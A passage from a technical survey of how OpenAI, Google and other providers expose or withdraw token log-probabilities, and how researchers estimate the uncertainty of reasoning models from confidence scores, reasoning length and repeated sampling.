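The HMMT set has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. DeepSeek-8B's gain on it is about four problems, and GPT-OSS-120B's loss is about one. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to confident but wrong runs. Weighting the votes by average confidence without discarding any runs changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

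A second version stops a run as soon as its confidence falls below a threshold set from 16 complete runs on the same problem. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, this version used 84.7% fewer tokens than a majority vote over 512 runs, and its accuracy was 97.9%, compared with 97.1% for the vote.

Anyone can try DeepConf on GPT-OSS, whose weights OpenAI published, but not on o1. Customers of closed models can't use it because they receive no log-probabilities for the reasoning. The usual limit of 20 tokens per position would not prevent this, since later tests computed the same measure from 20.

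### Reasoning tokens compared with answer tokens

An improvement in score-weighted voting does not show how well the score identifies wrong answers. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the example of four wrong runs that agree, each with a score of 1, and one right run with a score of 2. The score ranks the right run above all the wrong ones, but the wrong answer wins the weighted vote by four to two.

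They therefore measured ranking directly, using five open reasoning models on two years of AIME and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They used AUROC within each question to test whether a score can pick out the right answers among several attempts. They used the C-index to test whether a score can pick out the questions a model usually gets right. The C-index is the chance that, of two questions with different success rates, the one with the higher rate also has the higher average score. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures.

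The table shows results for the logit gap, the difference in log-probability between the most likely and the twentieth most likely token, averaged over the reasoning and the visible response.

| Model | Attempts at the same question (AUROC) | Different questions (C-index) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.674 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.647 | 0.758 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.656 | 0.776 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.568 | 0.732 |
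| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.529 | 0.668 |
| Average | 0.615 | 0.740 |

DeepConf's measure, averaged over the whole run, did about as well as the logit gap. Entropy and the log-probability of the top token averaged only about 0.53 within questions. Part of the advantage across questions comes from very easy and very hard ones. When Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with both right and wrong attempts, the average C-index for the logit gap fell from 0.740 to 0.666.

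They then computed the logit gap separately for the reasoning, the visible response, and the final answer within that response. Within questions, the answer tokens did best in four of the five models, but their average AUROC was only 0.633. Across questions, the reasoning or the whole visible response did better than the answer alone in every model.

Most customers send each question once and want to know which answers to check, so they need a score that works across questions. The study came close to testing this by comparing right answers to some questions with wrong answers to others. The right answer had the higher logit gap over the whole run 80% of the time. Log-probabilities for the visible response might have helped customers tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but log-probabilities for the answer alone would have helped less.

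The first 1,000 tokens of a run indicated how hard the question was for the model, while evidence of whether a particular run was right appeared mostly near its end. Zhou and colleagues used the early tokens to decide how many runs each question needed and the last 500 to weight the votes. Their method was 79.54% accurate, compared with 78.71% for a majority vote of 256 runs, and used 82.4% fewer tokens. Customers cannot see the early tokens when they use a closed reasoning model.

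### Token counts and the length of reasoning

OpenAI does report how many reasoning tokens a response used. An example in its *Reasoning models* guide, as of June 2026, has 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning tokens. Log-probabilities for the visible text would have covered at most 14% of what the model generated. The reasoning-token count may still provide much of the information that the hidden log-probabilities would.

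Mallappa (2026) tested this in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The model made 16 attempts at each of 200 competition problems from MATH500 and 300 school problems from GSM8K. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem.

| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone, shorter is better | 0.715 | 0.636 |
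| DeepConf's lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest window, after removing the effect of length | 0.486 | 0.520 |

The lowest window is usually lower in a longer run because confidence drifts slowly, so a longer run has more chances to reach a low point. When Mallappa extended the portion of a run studied from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens on MATH500, confidence in its lowest window fell by 0.74. Shuffling the same tokens, which removes the slow drift, reduced the fall to 0.15.

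If larger models behave the same way, customers lose less when the reasoning's log-probabilities are hidden than DeepConf's results suggest, because they can still compare token counts. The evidence is limited, since only 31 of the MATH500 problems and 96 of the GSM8K problems had both right and wrong answers, and many runs were shorter than DeepConf's window. Zhou and colleagues also found that confidence near the end of a run was often more informative than the average over the whole run.

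Other measures of the reasoning seem to capture more than its length. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) counts the reasoning tokens at which a second model diverges from the first. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, accuracy was about 97% to 99% with no such tokens and 24% to 29% with 11 or more. Dividing the count by the length of the reasoning weakened the pattern but did not remove it. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* predicts correctness from the shape of uncertainty over the run, such as its slope, and reports an AUROC of up to 0.807 across five models. Customers of closed reasoning models cannot compute either measure.

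Several studies support length as a signal on its own. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) found it comparable to the confidence a model states when asked. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.838 to 0.929 for length on MATH-500 across eight models. These are much higher than Mallappa's, probably because they compare answers across different questions, and harder questions lead to longer reasoning. The study disputes an earlier claim that length becomes informative only after reasoning training, since models without that training averaged 0.878 and reasoning models averaged 0.872.

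Length transfers badly between kinds of task. In the same study, its AUROC fell by 0.079 to 0.220 outside the original domain, more than any other signal's. The relationship between length and correctness can even reverse. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 had an F1 score of 0.50 on the quarter of texts where it reasoned least and 0.58 on the quarter where it reasoned most.

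Even where longer reasoning is associated with more errors, the lengths for right and wrong answers can overlap substantially. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) gave models counting problems beyond their usual capacity. The median run used about 2,100 reasoning tokens when the answer was right and 2,700 when it was wrong, a difference too small to judge a single answer by. Runs that returned no number used about 6,400, nearly always because they reached the token limit, but a missing answer is obvious without measuring length. *U-Space* (2026) also concludes that length is useful in aggregate but not sufficient for individual answers.

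The count also depends on the reasoning effort, which OpenAI lets customers choose. The model reasons more at higher settings, so a count of 5,000 at high effort may indicate less difficulty than 3,000 at low effort. To use length as a warning, a customer would have to keep the model and settings fixed and set the threshold using graded answers from their own task.

### Summaries

Some OpenAI models also return a summary of their reasoning, but only if the customer requests it. The summary is text without log-probabilities. In one of the company's examples, a user asks for the capital of France. The summary describes the answer as a well-known fact and mentions a plan to hint at the city's charm while keeping the reply brief.

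It is less clear whether such summaries predict errors than whether length does. The wording of the raw reasoning does provide some evidence of errors. Mallappa counted words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often mark the point where a model reconsiders. On MATH500 they appeared 6.7 times per thousand tokens in wrong runs and 5.8 times in right ones, and on GSM8K 7.7 and 6.9 times. *SELFDOUBT* similarly measures whether explicit checking offsets the doubt a model expresses in its reasoning. It requires no log-probabilities, which makes it attractive for closed models.

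However, summarising may remove differences this small. A summariser may drop some instances of "Wait", and it might turn three failed attempts and a guess into an orderly account. The customer would then be measuring the summariser's style as well as the model's uncertainty. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* notes that some providers show only a paraphrase of the hidden reasoning and that even the visible reasoning is not a faithful record of the model's internal computation.

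### Encrypted reasoning and the safeguard against distillation

OpenAI also returns the reasoning tokens themselves in a reasoning item, encrypted so that customers cannot read them. It does this because a model that calls an outside tool, such as a search engine, may need its earlier reasoning when the result comes back. If OpenAI does not store the conversation, the customer has to keep the reasoning and send it back with the next request. In June 2026 OpenAI explained that customers had to ask for the encrypted content. By 22 November the API included it by default when OpenAI was not storing the response.

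These items do not help to measure uncertainty. The customer cannot read the text or its probabilities, and sending an item back makes the model continue from the same reasoning. At best this would reveal more about p(y | x, z) for one z, but the customer needs to know how the answer varies across different reasoning.

The November guide states that reasoning items remain opaque and that the API does not return their text. It also says that OpenAI removes an item that a customer sends back if the customer switches to another model family or a less capable model, or if the organisation or user changes during the conversation. From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI also removes an item if the customer has edited the part of the conversation that precedes it or changed the identifier for the end user. OpenAI calls the removal "one of our safeguards against distillation", the training of one model to imitate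 another from its outputs. The June version of the guide had no passage about removal.

The safeguard makes Willison's 2024 reading of "competitive advantage" more plausible, since it shows that OpenAI worries about others training on its models' reasoning. But the safeguard concerns the reuse of encrypted items, and OpenAI does not give distillation as its reason for withholding log-probabilities. The same worry could apply to log-probabilities, because a student model can learn more from the probabilities of several possible tokens than from the one token the teacher chose.

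## October 2025 to December 2026: withdrawals and what each provider now returns

Google made log-probabilities an official feature of its Gemini models in July 2025, but by August 2026 it no longer returned them for newer models. OpenAI did not return them for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It offered them again from GPT-5.1 on, but only when customers switch reasoning off, which its most capable GPT-6 models do not allow.

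### Google's launch on Vertex AI

Google sells access to Gemini through two services. Vertex AI is part of its cloud platform for businesses, and the Gemini API is a simpler service for developers who sign up through Google's AI Studio website.

Before the launch, users had trouble getting log-probabilities from Gemini. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer wanted a confidence value for particular entries in a long structured answer but could find only an average over the whole answer. Gemini 1.5 Flash accepted requests for token-level values, but after three requests the developer got an error message about reaching the daily maximum for requests with log-probabilities. Another user tried four Gemini models and got a message each time that the model did not support log-probabilities.

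Dong's guide of 16 July 2025 presented log-probabilities as a new official feature on Vertex AI, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the example. Dong suggests accepting labels above a threshold, and also suggests sending a label to a person when the log-probabilities of the two most likely labels differ by less than a chosen margin. In the restaurant example they differ by 4.80, so "Neutral" would pass without review at a margin of 1. Dong also shows how to build an auto-complete tool whose suggestions narrow to words such as "diversity" and "food" as a simulated user types "The best thing about living in Toronto is the".

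The guide's most ambitious use of log-probabilities is to check whether the documents a search system supplied support an answer. Dong averages the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens and compares three cases based on an invented knowledge base. The average was highest when the search had found the right material. Three cases illustrate the method but are too few to test it. The average measures how predictable the answer's wording is given the documents, so an answer that copies a false statement from a document would presumably score well too.

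Access still depended on how a customer reached the model. According to the documentation for Pydantic, a software library for building applications on language models, Gemini's log-probabilities work only on Vertex AI and only when the response is not streamed. Google also accepts requests in OpenAI's format, but according to a reply to Jiri_Podivin in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, this route did not yet support log-probabilities for Gemini.

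### Google's withdrawal, from October 2025

In October 2025, Gemini API customers found that requests for log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash had stopped working overnight. The first user to report the problem in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* had changed nothing in their code. Another dated the change to 24 October, and a third could find no announcement. Gemini 2.0 Flash still returned the values. One user found that Vertex AI also still returned them, even for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another, who had relied on the feature for almost a year, described it as very inconsistent, with access moving back and forth between the two services.

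In December 2025, Google's *Content generation parameters* for Vertex AI still explained how to request log-probabilities for 1 to 20 candidate tokens per position, and in March 2026 the API reference still described both settings needed to do so.

Vertex AI customers then lost access to log-probabilities for the newer models. In the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported that the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had returned log-probabilities until one day both returned an error. A second user confirmed this, guessed that Google was about to move the models from preview to full release, and then added that log-probabilities had stopped working for Gemini 2.5 too.

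J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned log-probabilities, so that last loss was either temporary or did not affect all users. The newest models by then, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash, did not return them on either service. J_Kvt asked Google whether this was a bug or a decision, and whether the feature would come back. The reply, posted on the forum by August 2026, says that the behaviour is "WAI" ("working as intended") and that Google no longer returns log-probabilities for 3.X models. It gives no reason and does not mention future models.

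A short forum reply is weaker evidence than an official notice, but a change in Google's documentation supports it. In September 2026, *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*, the Japanese edition of Google's parameter page, had no section on log-probabilities. It kept the neighbouring section on the seed setting and used Gemini 3.5 Flash in an example, so an outdated translation is unlikely to explain the missing section.

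Log-probabilities are also missing from the Interactions API, Google's newer way of sending requests to Gemini. LossFunctionary noticed this while moving a program from the older API and reported it in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*. According to a reply, the omission is intentional, and the new API dropped the list of candidate answers so that developers could get the single best answer directly. The older API stores log-probabilities inside each candidate, so removing the list also removed their place in the response, but Google could have attached them to the single answer instead.

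Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash in a notice dated 2 November 2026, which Releasebot, a site that collects software announcements, reproduces in its *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. From 1 December, the Gemini API was to answer requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini API customers had already lost log-probabilities for Gemini 2.5 a year earlier, so the notice matters more for Vertex AI customers, though Google may follow a different timetable there.

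It is less clear whether Gemini 4 returns log-probabilities. Google made Gemini 4 Argon, its most capable model, generally available on 13 October 2026. The forum reply covers only 3.X models, and the Japanese parameter page is older than the release. Google had removed the instructions by then, and its newer API has no field for log-probabilities, so Argon probably does not return them.

### OpenAI's "none" rule

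OpenAI lists four values for GPT-5's reasoning effort, from "minimal" to "high". Customers could make the model reason very little but could not turn reasoning off, and a request for log-probabilities returned the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, also accepts the value "none". With this setting the model answers straight away, like GPT-4o, and the API returns log-probabilities. OpenAI does not seem to have advertised the change. A user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* says that log-probabilities were not among the features announced for GPT-5.1 but confirms that they worked.

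By late 2026, OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* told developers to remove the log-probability settings, temperature and top_p from a request unless the reasoning effort was "none". The rule applies to both Chat Completions, OpenAI's older chat interface, and the newer Responses API, which at first had no field for log-probabilities.

Customers can therefore get log-probabilities only from GPT-6 models that accept "none". GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra accept it, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models says that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject it. The guide recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for most reasoning tasks, so customers who follow that advice get no log-probabilities. Luna, the cheapest GPT-6 model, returns them. OpenAI added GPT-6.1 Terra between October and November 2026, so not every new model has reduced access.

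OpenAI returns log-probabilities when reasoning is set to "none", which suits some of their uses well. It recommends this setting for tasks that need a fast response and don't benefit from reasoning, such as classification. Log-probabilities are also easiest to use for classification tasks such as sorting messages or reviews, because the answer is a single label. For a difficult mathematics problem, however, switching reasoning off to get log-probabilities is likely to make the answer worse.

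Running the model again without reasoning doesn't get round this. Suppose GPT-6 Luna answers B with reasoning switched on, and the customer then repeats the question with effort "none" and finds that B has a probability of 0.15. That is the chance that the model would have written B without reasoning. B may well be right if reasoning corrected the answer the model would otherwise have given. The low probability might still be a useful sign that the question is hard, but the customer would have to test that on questions with known answers.

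### The end of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 have no reasoning to switch off, so they return log-probabilities without any special setting. OpenAI plans to shut down both models and their "mini" versions on 14 January 2027.

| Model | Log-probabilities | Notice | Shutdown | Replacement OpenAI recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | GPT-6 Luna |
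| GPT-5 | No | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| GPT-5 mini | No | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra |
| GPT-5 nano | No | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | GPT-6 Luna |
| GPT-5.1 | With effort "none" | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | GPT-6 Sol |

OpenAI gave customers of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months to move to other models. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised versions, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster timetable. The policy does not include a reason for the shorter notice.

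GPT-6 Luna, the recommended replacement for GPT-4o, can return log-probabilities only when reasoning effort is set to "none". The default is medium, so developers who switch from GPT-4o need to change the effort setting as well as the model name. Customers who move from GPT-5 mini or nano to Terra or Luna can gain access to log-probabilities.

Companies will also need to retest any probability threshold they use. For example, a company may accept GPT-4o's labels above a probability of 0.95 because 98% of such labels were right, but that share may differ for Luna. OpenAI will shut down fine-tuned versions on the same day as the models they come from, and from 6 January 2027 its remaining fine-tuning customers will no longer be able to train new ones.

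The shutdowns will also prevent researchers from repeating earlier log-probability experiments on the original models through the standard API. OpenAI's API reference gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4.1 nano. Together with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, these are most of the closed models whose log-probabilities outsiders have studied, including the GPT-4.1 that answered "heads" on every coin flip. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model through its sales team, but this is unlikely to be practical for a small research group.

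### What users report about the remaining access

Customers have reported on OpenAI's forum that some models don't return log-probabilities even though they qualify under OpenAI's rule. Nobody has checked these reports systematically, and OpenAI may since have fixed some of the faults.

The user who started the thread on GPT-5.2 set the effort to "none" and received a general server error. The same request had worked a few days earlier and still worked with GPT-5.1. Another user then ran a series of tests on the Responses API, where one setting turns on log-probabilities and another sets the number of alternatives per position.

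| Request | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities on, no number of alternatives | Works | Works |
| Number of alternatives set, log-probabilities not on | No values | No values |
| Log-probabilities on, one alternative | Works | Works |
| Log-probabilities on, two or more alternatives | Works for up to five | Server error |

The server error looks more like a fault than a policy, because OpenAI's API has a separate error message for requests it does not allow. According to a later post, GPT-5.4 had begun to return 20 alternatives while GPT-5.4 mini still produced a server error, which supports this reading.

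While the fault lasted, these models returned log-probabilities for little more than the sampled token, instead of for the top k tokens. This is enough to calculate perplexity but not to compare the probabilities of different labels.

In the same thread, one user says that these models used to return an error for any top_p other than 0.98. They later accepted other values, but the user suspected that the API might be ignoring them. If top_p is always 0.98, the model never samples the least likely tokens, which together hold up to 2% of the probability. Repeated answers would then vary slightly less than the log-probabilities imply.

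Requests that use structured outputs, a feature that forces the answer to follow a format the customer defines, such as a fixed set of labels, may return no log-probabilities. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer wanted log-probabilities as a simple confidence score for labels. For the message "Hello!", GPT-5.1 returned nine log-probabilities without structured outputs and none with them. The developer saw the same with GPT-5.2, but GPT-4.1 returned log-probabilities in both cases.

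Dong's restaurant example relies on this combination. It restricts Gemini to three labels and then compares their log-probabilities. A GPT-5.1 customer with the same problem would have to give up the fixed output format, ask for a one-word label in the prompt, and add up the probabilities of the different spellings of each label.

In *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response*, a user of an older model, a version of GPT-4.1, reports that log-probabilities were also sometimes missing from otherwise normal responses.

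An empty list of log-probabilities can do more harm than an error message. A program that sums the list without checking whether it is empty would get a sequence log-probability of 0, which corresponds to a probability of 1, and treat the answer as completely certain. It should send such answers to a person instead.

### Access by provider

The table shows what customers could get from each group of models, and the basis for each entry. Documentation from 2026 covers only OpenAI and Google, and some Google entries rely on forum posts. The evidence for the other companies comes from researchers' tests in 2023 and 2025, so their current terms may differ.

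| Provider and models | Largest k | Conditions | Prompt log-probabilities | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | 20 | Until 14 January 2027 | No | Documentation, November 2026 |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | 20, with server errors on some models | Effort "none" | No | Users' tests |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | 20 | Effort "none" | No | Documentation, November 2026 |
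| OpenAI: GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | None | – | No | Documentation, October and November 2026 |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 on Vertex AI | 20 | No streaming | No | Documentation, December 2025; J_Kvt's report, by August 2026 |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 on the Gemini API | None | – | No | Users' reports, October 2025 |
| Google: Gemini 3.X | None | – | No | Forum reply, by August 2026 |
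| DeepSeek: DeepSeek-Chat | 20 | – | Not tested | Toney-Wails and Wails, November 2025 |
| xAI's Grok 4, Microsoft's Azure, hosts of open-weight models | A top-k list | Varied by endpoint | Not tested | Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 |
| Anthropic: Claude 1, Claude 2 | None | – | No | Tian and colleagues, 2023 |

OpenAI may return fewer alternatives than the customer requested, even within its limit of 20, according to its API reference. The reference also describes a separate list for refusals, which lets a customer see how probable the wording of a refusal was. This could help in studying how firmly a model refuses.

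Log-probabilities for the prompt are not available for any closed model in the table. Customers who need them have to run an open-weight model on their own machines or find a host that provides them.

### Reasons the providers have given

The two companies have said very little about why they limit log-probabilities. OpenAI's March 2024 change was a direct response to the rank attack, but it left the 20 most likely tokens available. OpenAI has explained why it hides a model's reasoning, but that explanation does not cover the log-probabilities of the visible answer. The GPT-5 error message and the GPT-6 guide each state a rule without giving a reason.

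Google's explanation to customers consists of the two forum replies. In the reply about 3.X models, Google says only that the change is intended. In the reply about the Interactions API, it gives simplicity as the reason. That may explain why the Interactions API has no log-probabilities, but not why Google also removed them from the older API, which still has the candidate list.

### Reasons that outsiders infer

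Model stealing is the oldest explanation for the restrictions. It fits those of March 2024 well but the later ones less well. OpenAI had already separated log-probabilities from logit bias, so a company worried mainly about its weights would gain little by withholding the remaining 20 log-probabilities.

Distillation is a more plausible motive, because even a short list of log-probabilities helps someone train an imitation. OpenAI and Google do not return log-probabilities for their most capable models, which are the most attractive to copy. OpenAI also removes encrypted reasoning items from some conversations to prevent distillation. But neither company has publicly connected distillation with log-probabilities.

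Distillation does not seem to be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's rule also removes temperature and top_p, which do not directly reveal probabilities. Google's notice about Gemini 2.5 similarly lists the removal of sampling settings among the changes customers must prepare for when moving to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both companies seem to be removing sampling controls in general from reasoning models, perhaps because they have tuned those models for fixed settings. They may have removed log-probabilities as part of the same simplification.

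The companies may also want to save money or engineering work. Google's daily limit on requests with log-probabilities in the Gemini 1.5 period suggests that they were scarce or expensive to provide, although a limit would also slow down anyone collecting data to copy the model. The errors on GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 show that the feature takes work to maintain. But expense and engineering work can't have made it impossible to return log-probabilities for reasoning models, because Google did so for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Vertex AI.

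A user in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* suggests that OpenAI withheld log-probabilities because they had become unreliable and revealed things the company would rather not show, such as how much a model's output varies between identical requests. Log-probabilities can expose such information, and outsiders have since used them to detect the number format of OpenAI's models and unannounced changes at several providers. However, the user's explanation of OpenAI's motive is still a guess.

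These explanations are compatible, and the public evidence is not enough to determine how much each contributed. Distillation and simplification best fit the pattern of 2025 and 2026. Distillation explains why the strongest models are the ones affected, and simplification explains why providers also removed the sampling settings.

### The case for giving researchers and auditors more

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues (2024) argue that outside auditors should have better access than ordinary customers, because an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss too much. They favour access to a model's weights, internal activations and gradients, which allows stronger attacks and closer study of how the model works. They also want auditors to see how the company built and tested its system. To guard against leaks, they discuss technical,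 physical and legal safeguards.

Log-probabilities are a much smaller request than weights, and they are enough to test whether a model is overconfident about medical questions. An auditor could compare the probability the model assigns to each answer with the share of answers that are right, as OpenAI did in its GPT-4 technical report. Without log-probabilities, the auditor can test only the model's stated confidence or the agreement among repeated answers. Log-probabilities would also make it much cheaper to check that the model under audit is the one customers use, because comparing the values for a single token can reveal a small change in the weights.

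Providers have already given some outsiders special access. Researchers at Microsoft could measure GPT-4's probabilities on medical questions when other customers could not, and OpenAI let outside researchers test the rank attack on five of its models. In both cases the company chose who got access, which makes the work hard for others to repeat and may exclude critics the company does not trust.

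The providers have reasonable objections to opening the feature to everyone. They cannot easily tell researchers from competitors by their requests, since measuring calibration and collecting data for distillation both involve thousands of questions. The rank attack also showed that a harmless-looking combination of features can reveal more than expected. For reasoning models, the values may also be less useful than customers assume. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on open models, the log-probabilities of the answer tokens were only slightly better than guessing at identifying correct attempts at a question.

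Restricting access to approved auditors would address the first objection, if someone other than the provider decided who qualifies. A provider could also calculate an uncertainty score itself and return only the result. The top-20 lists for a 500-token answer contain 10,000 log-probabilities, whereas perplexity is a single number and would be far less useful for training an imitation of the model. The provider could calculate the exact entropy from the whole vocabulary, which no customer can do from 20 tokens. It could also score the hidden reasoning, for example by its least confident stretch, without showing any of the text.

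Such scores would also carry risks. Someone could send many slightly different requests and combine the results, which is how the rank attack recovered logits without any log-probabilities. A limit on the number of requests would make this harder. Auditors would also have to trust the provider's calculation, unless they could check a sample of the scores against the underlying log-probabilities.

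## 2024 to 2026: estimating uncertainty from repeated answers and stated confidence

Customers who receive only text from a closed model can still estimate its uncertainty by sending a question several times and comparing the answers, as SelfCheckGPT did, or by asking the model how confident it is, as Tian and colleagues did. Both methods date from 2023, before reasoning models. Later studies tested them on newer models, and a few compared them with log-probabilities from the same model.

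### Semantic entropy by counting

The original version of semantic entropy weights each meaning by the probabilities of the answers that express it. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, wanted to use it on GPT-4, which did not yet return log-probabilities, so they replaced the probabilities with counts. They sample n answers, group them by meaning, and treat each group's share of the answers as its probability. If group c contains n_c answers, then

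SE(x) ≈ −Σ (n_c / n) ln(n_c / n)

If a user asks a model ten times when a bridge opened, and six answers give 1932, three give 1930 and one gives 1931, the entropy of the answers is about 0.90 nats (0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23). Ten matching answers would give 0. Ten different answers would give ln 10, or 2.30, which is the highest entropy ten answers can have, however uncertain the model is.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with the random draw. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. The researchers tested six open chat models on five sets of questions, with ten answers per question. Semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for ordinary entropy over exact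 wordings. Those figures use token probabilities, but the version that only counts answers did about as well.

The result depends on the grouping step. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes only "1998". Because the year alone does not imply the full date, the method put the answers in separate groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain.

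Longer texts need another step, because two biographies can agree on some facts and differ on others. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the researchers calculated the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. Averaging this entropy over a claim's questions detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

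### The limits of ten answers

The share of ten answers that agree is only a rough estimate of a probability, as in the earlier example of a reasoning model. If the true probability is 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 0.145, so getting five or nine matching answers would be unsurprising. Halving the error takes 40 answers, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 84.

Small samples also hide disagreement. If a model gives a second answer 10% of the time, there is still a 35% chance that ten answers will all match and the entropy will be zero. For an answer with a probability of 0.01, the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once follows from

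1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95

which requires n = 299. If the answer is a single token, a list of the 20 most likely tokens can show the same 1% in one request.

A user cannot estimate the probability of one exact long answer by counting how often it recurs. An answer of 100 tokens with an average log-probability of -0.2 has a probability of e⁻²⁰, so a user would have to send the question about 485 million times, on average, to see the same wording again. Counting can estimate the probability of a meaning, because many wordings share it, but it cannot replace perplexity or the sequence log-probability.

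McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, show that counting also makes semantic entropy too low on average, because meanings that never appear in the sample add nothing to it. They adapted a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have missed from a limited number of observations. The share of answers whose meaning appears only once serves as an estimate of the probability of all the unseen meanings. In the bridge example, this is one answer in ten, so the estimated coverage C is 0.9. The correction multiplies each observed share pᵢ by C and gives extra weight to groups that the sample could easily have missed:

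H = −Σ C pᵢ ln(C pᵢ) / (1 − (1 − C pᵢ)ⁿ)

This raises the entropy in the example from 0.90 to 1.06. The formula fails when all ten answers differ, because C is then zero. McCabe and colleagues avoid this by adding a second estimate of the number of meanings, based on how similar the answers are.

They compared estimates from ten answers with reference values calculated from 100 answers and their probabilities. On biomedical questions, across five open models, the mean squared error was 1.64 to 2.04 for plain counting and 0.69 to 0.83 for their version. A mean squared error of 1.64 means a typical error of about 1.3, which is large when ten answers can score at most 2.30.

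The error matters less when ranking answers by how doubtful they are. When McCabe and colleagues tested how well different scores flag wrong answers, two estimates of the number of meanings did better than all but one of the other text-only methods. A user can therefore use ten sampled answers per question to choose the most doubtful cases for review, but the entropy calculated from them is not an exact measurement.

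### The price of repeated requests

Ten answers use about ten times as many output tokens as one, and providers charge by the token. Reasoning adds to the cost because OpenAI also charges for the hidden tokens. Ten responses like the earlier example from OpenAI's guide would use 11,860 output tokens, of which the customer could read only 1,620. Requesting log-probabilities for a single response adds no output tokens.

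*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) gives relative costs for labelling tasks such as judging film reviews. Repeated sampling cost 4 times as much as requesting the label alone. Asking for a stated confidence once added little to the cost, but asking repeatedly cost 5 to 7.1 times as much as the label alone.

Customers of reasoning models also have less control over sampling. McCabe and colleagues drew their samples at a temperature of 1. OpenAI's "none" rule for GPT-6 models also covers temperature, so a customer who keeps reasoning on cannot raise it when all ten answers are alike. The counts still estimate how often the service gives each answer, including the variation from different hidden reasoning. But an entropy threshold from a study at one temperature may not suit a model running at another.

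### Eight methods on three closed models

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, tested how many of the usual methods remain usable on closed models. A computer-use agent is a model that operates a computer by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click. In the paper's benchmark, the model receives a screenshot and an instruction and returns the position of one click, which is correct if it falls inside the target's box.

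The researchers ran 27 methods on four open models and four datasets. For each item they collected one click without random sampling, five random samples, three clicks after rewording the instruction and three after altering the screenshot, for example by adding noise. They then tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro without access to log-probabilities or internal computations. This ruled out five methods that use logits, five that measure density or train a probe on the model's internal states, and three that use attention, the weights that control how much each token draws on earlier ones. They dropped six more, including P(True), because their formulas also need token probabilities.

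That left eight methods. Of the 19 excluded, 11 might have been usable with log-probabilities, but the other eight need internal data that none of the companies provides. Users had obtained log-probabilities from GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, so the restriction on that model is less complete than the benchmark suggests.

The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the four datasets.

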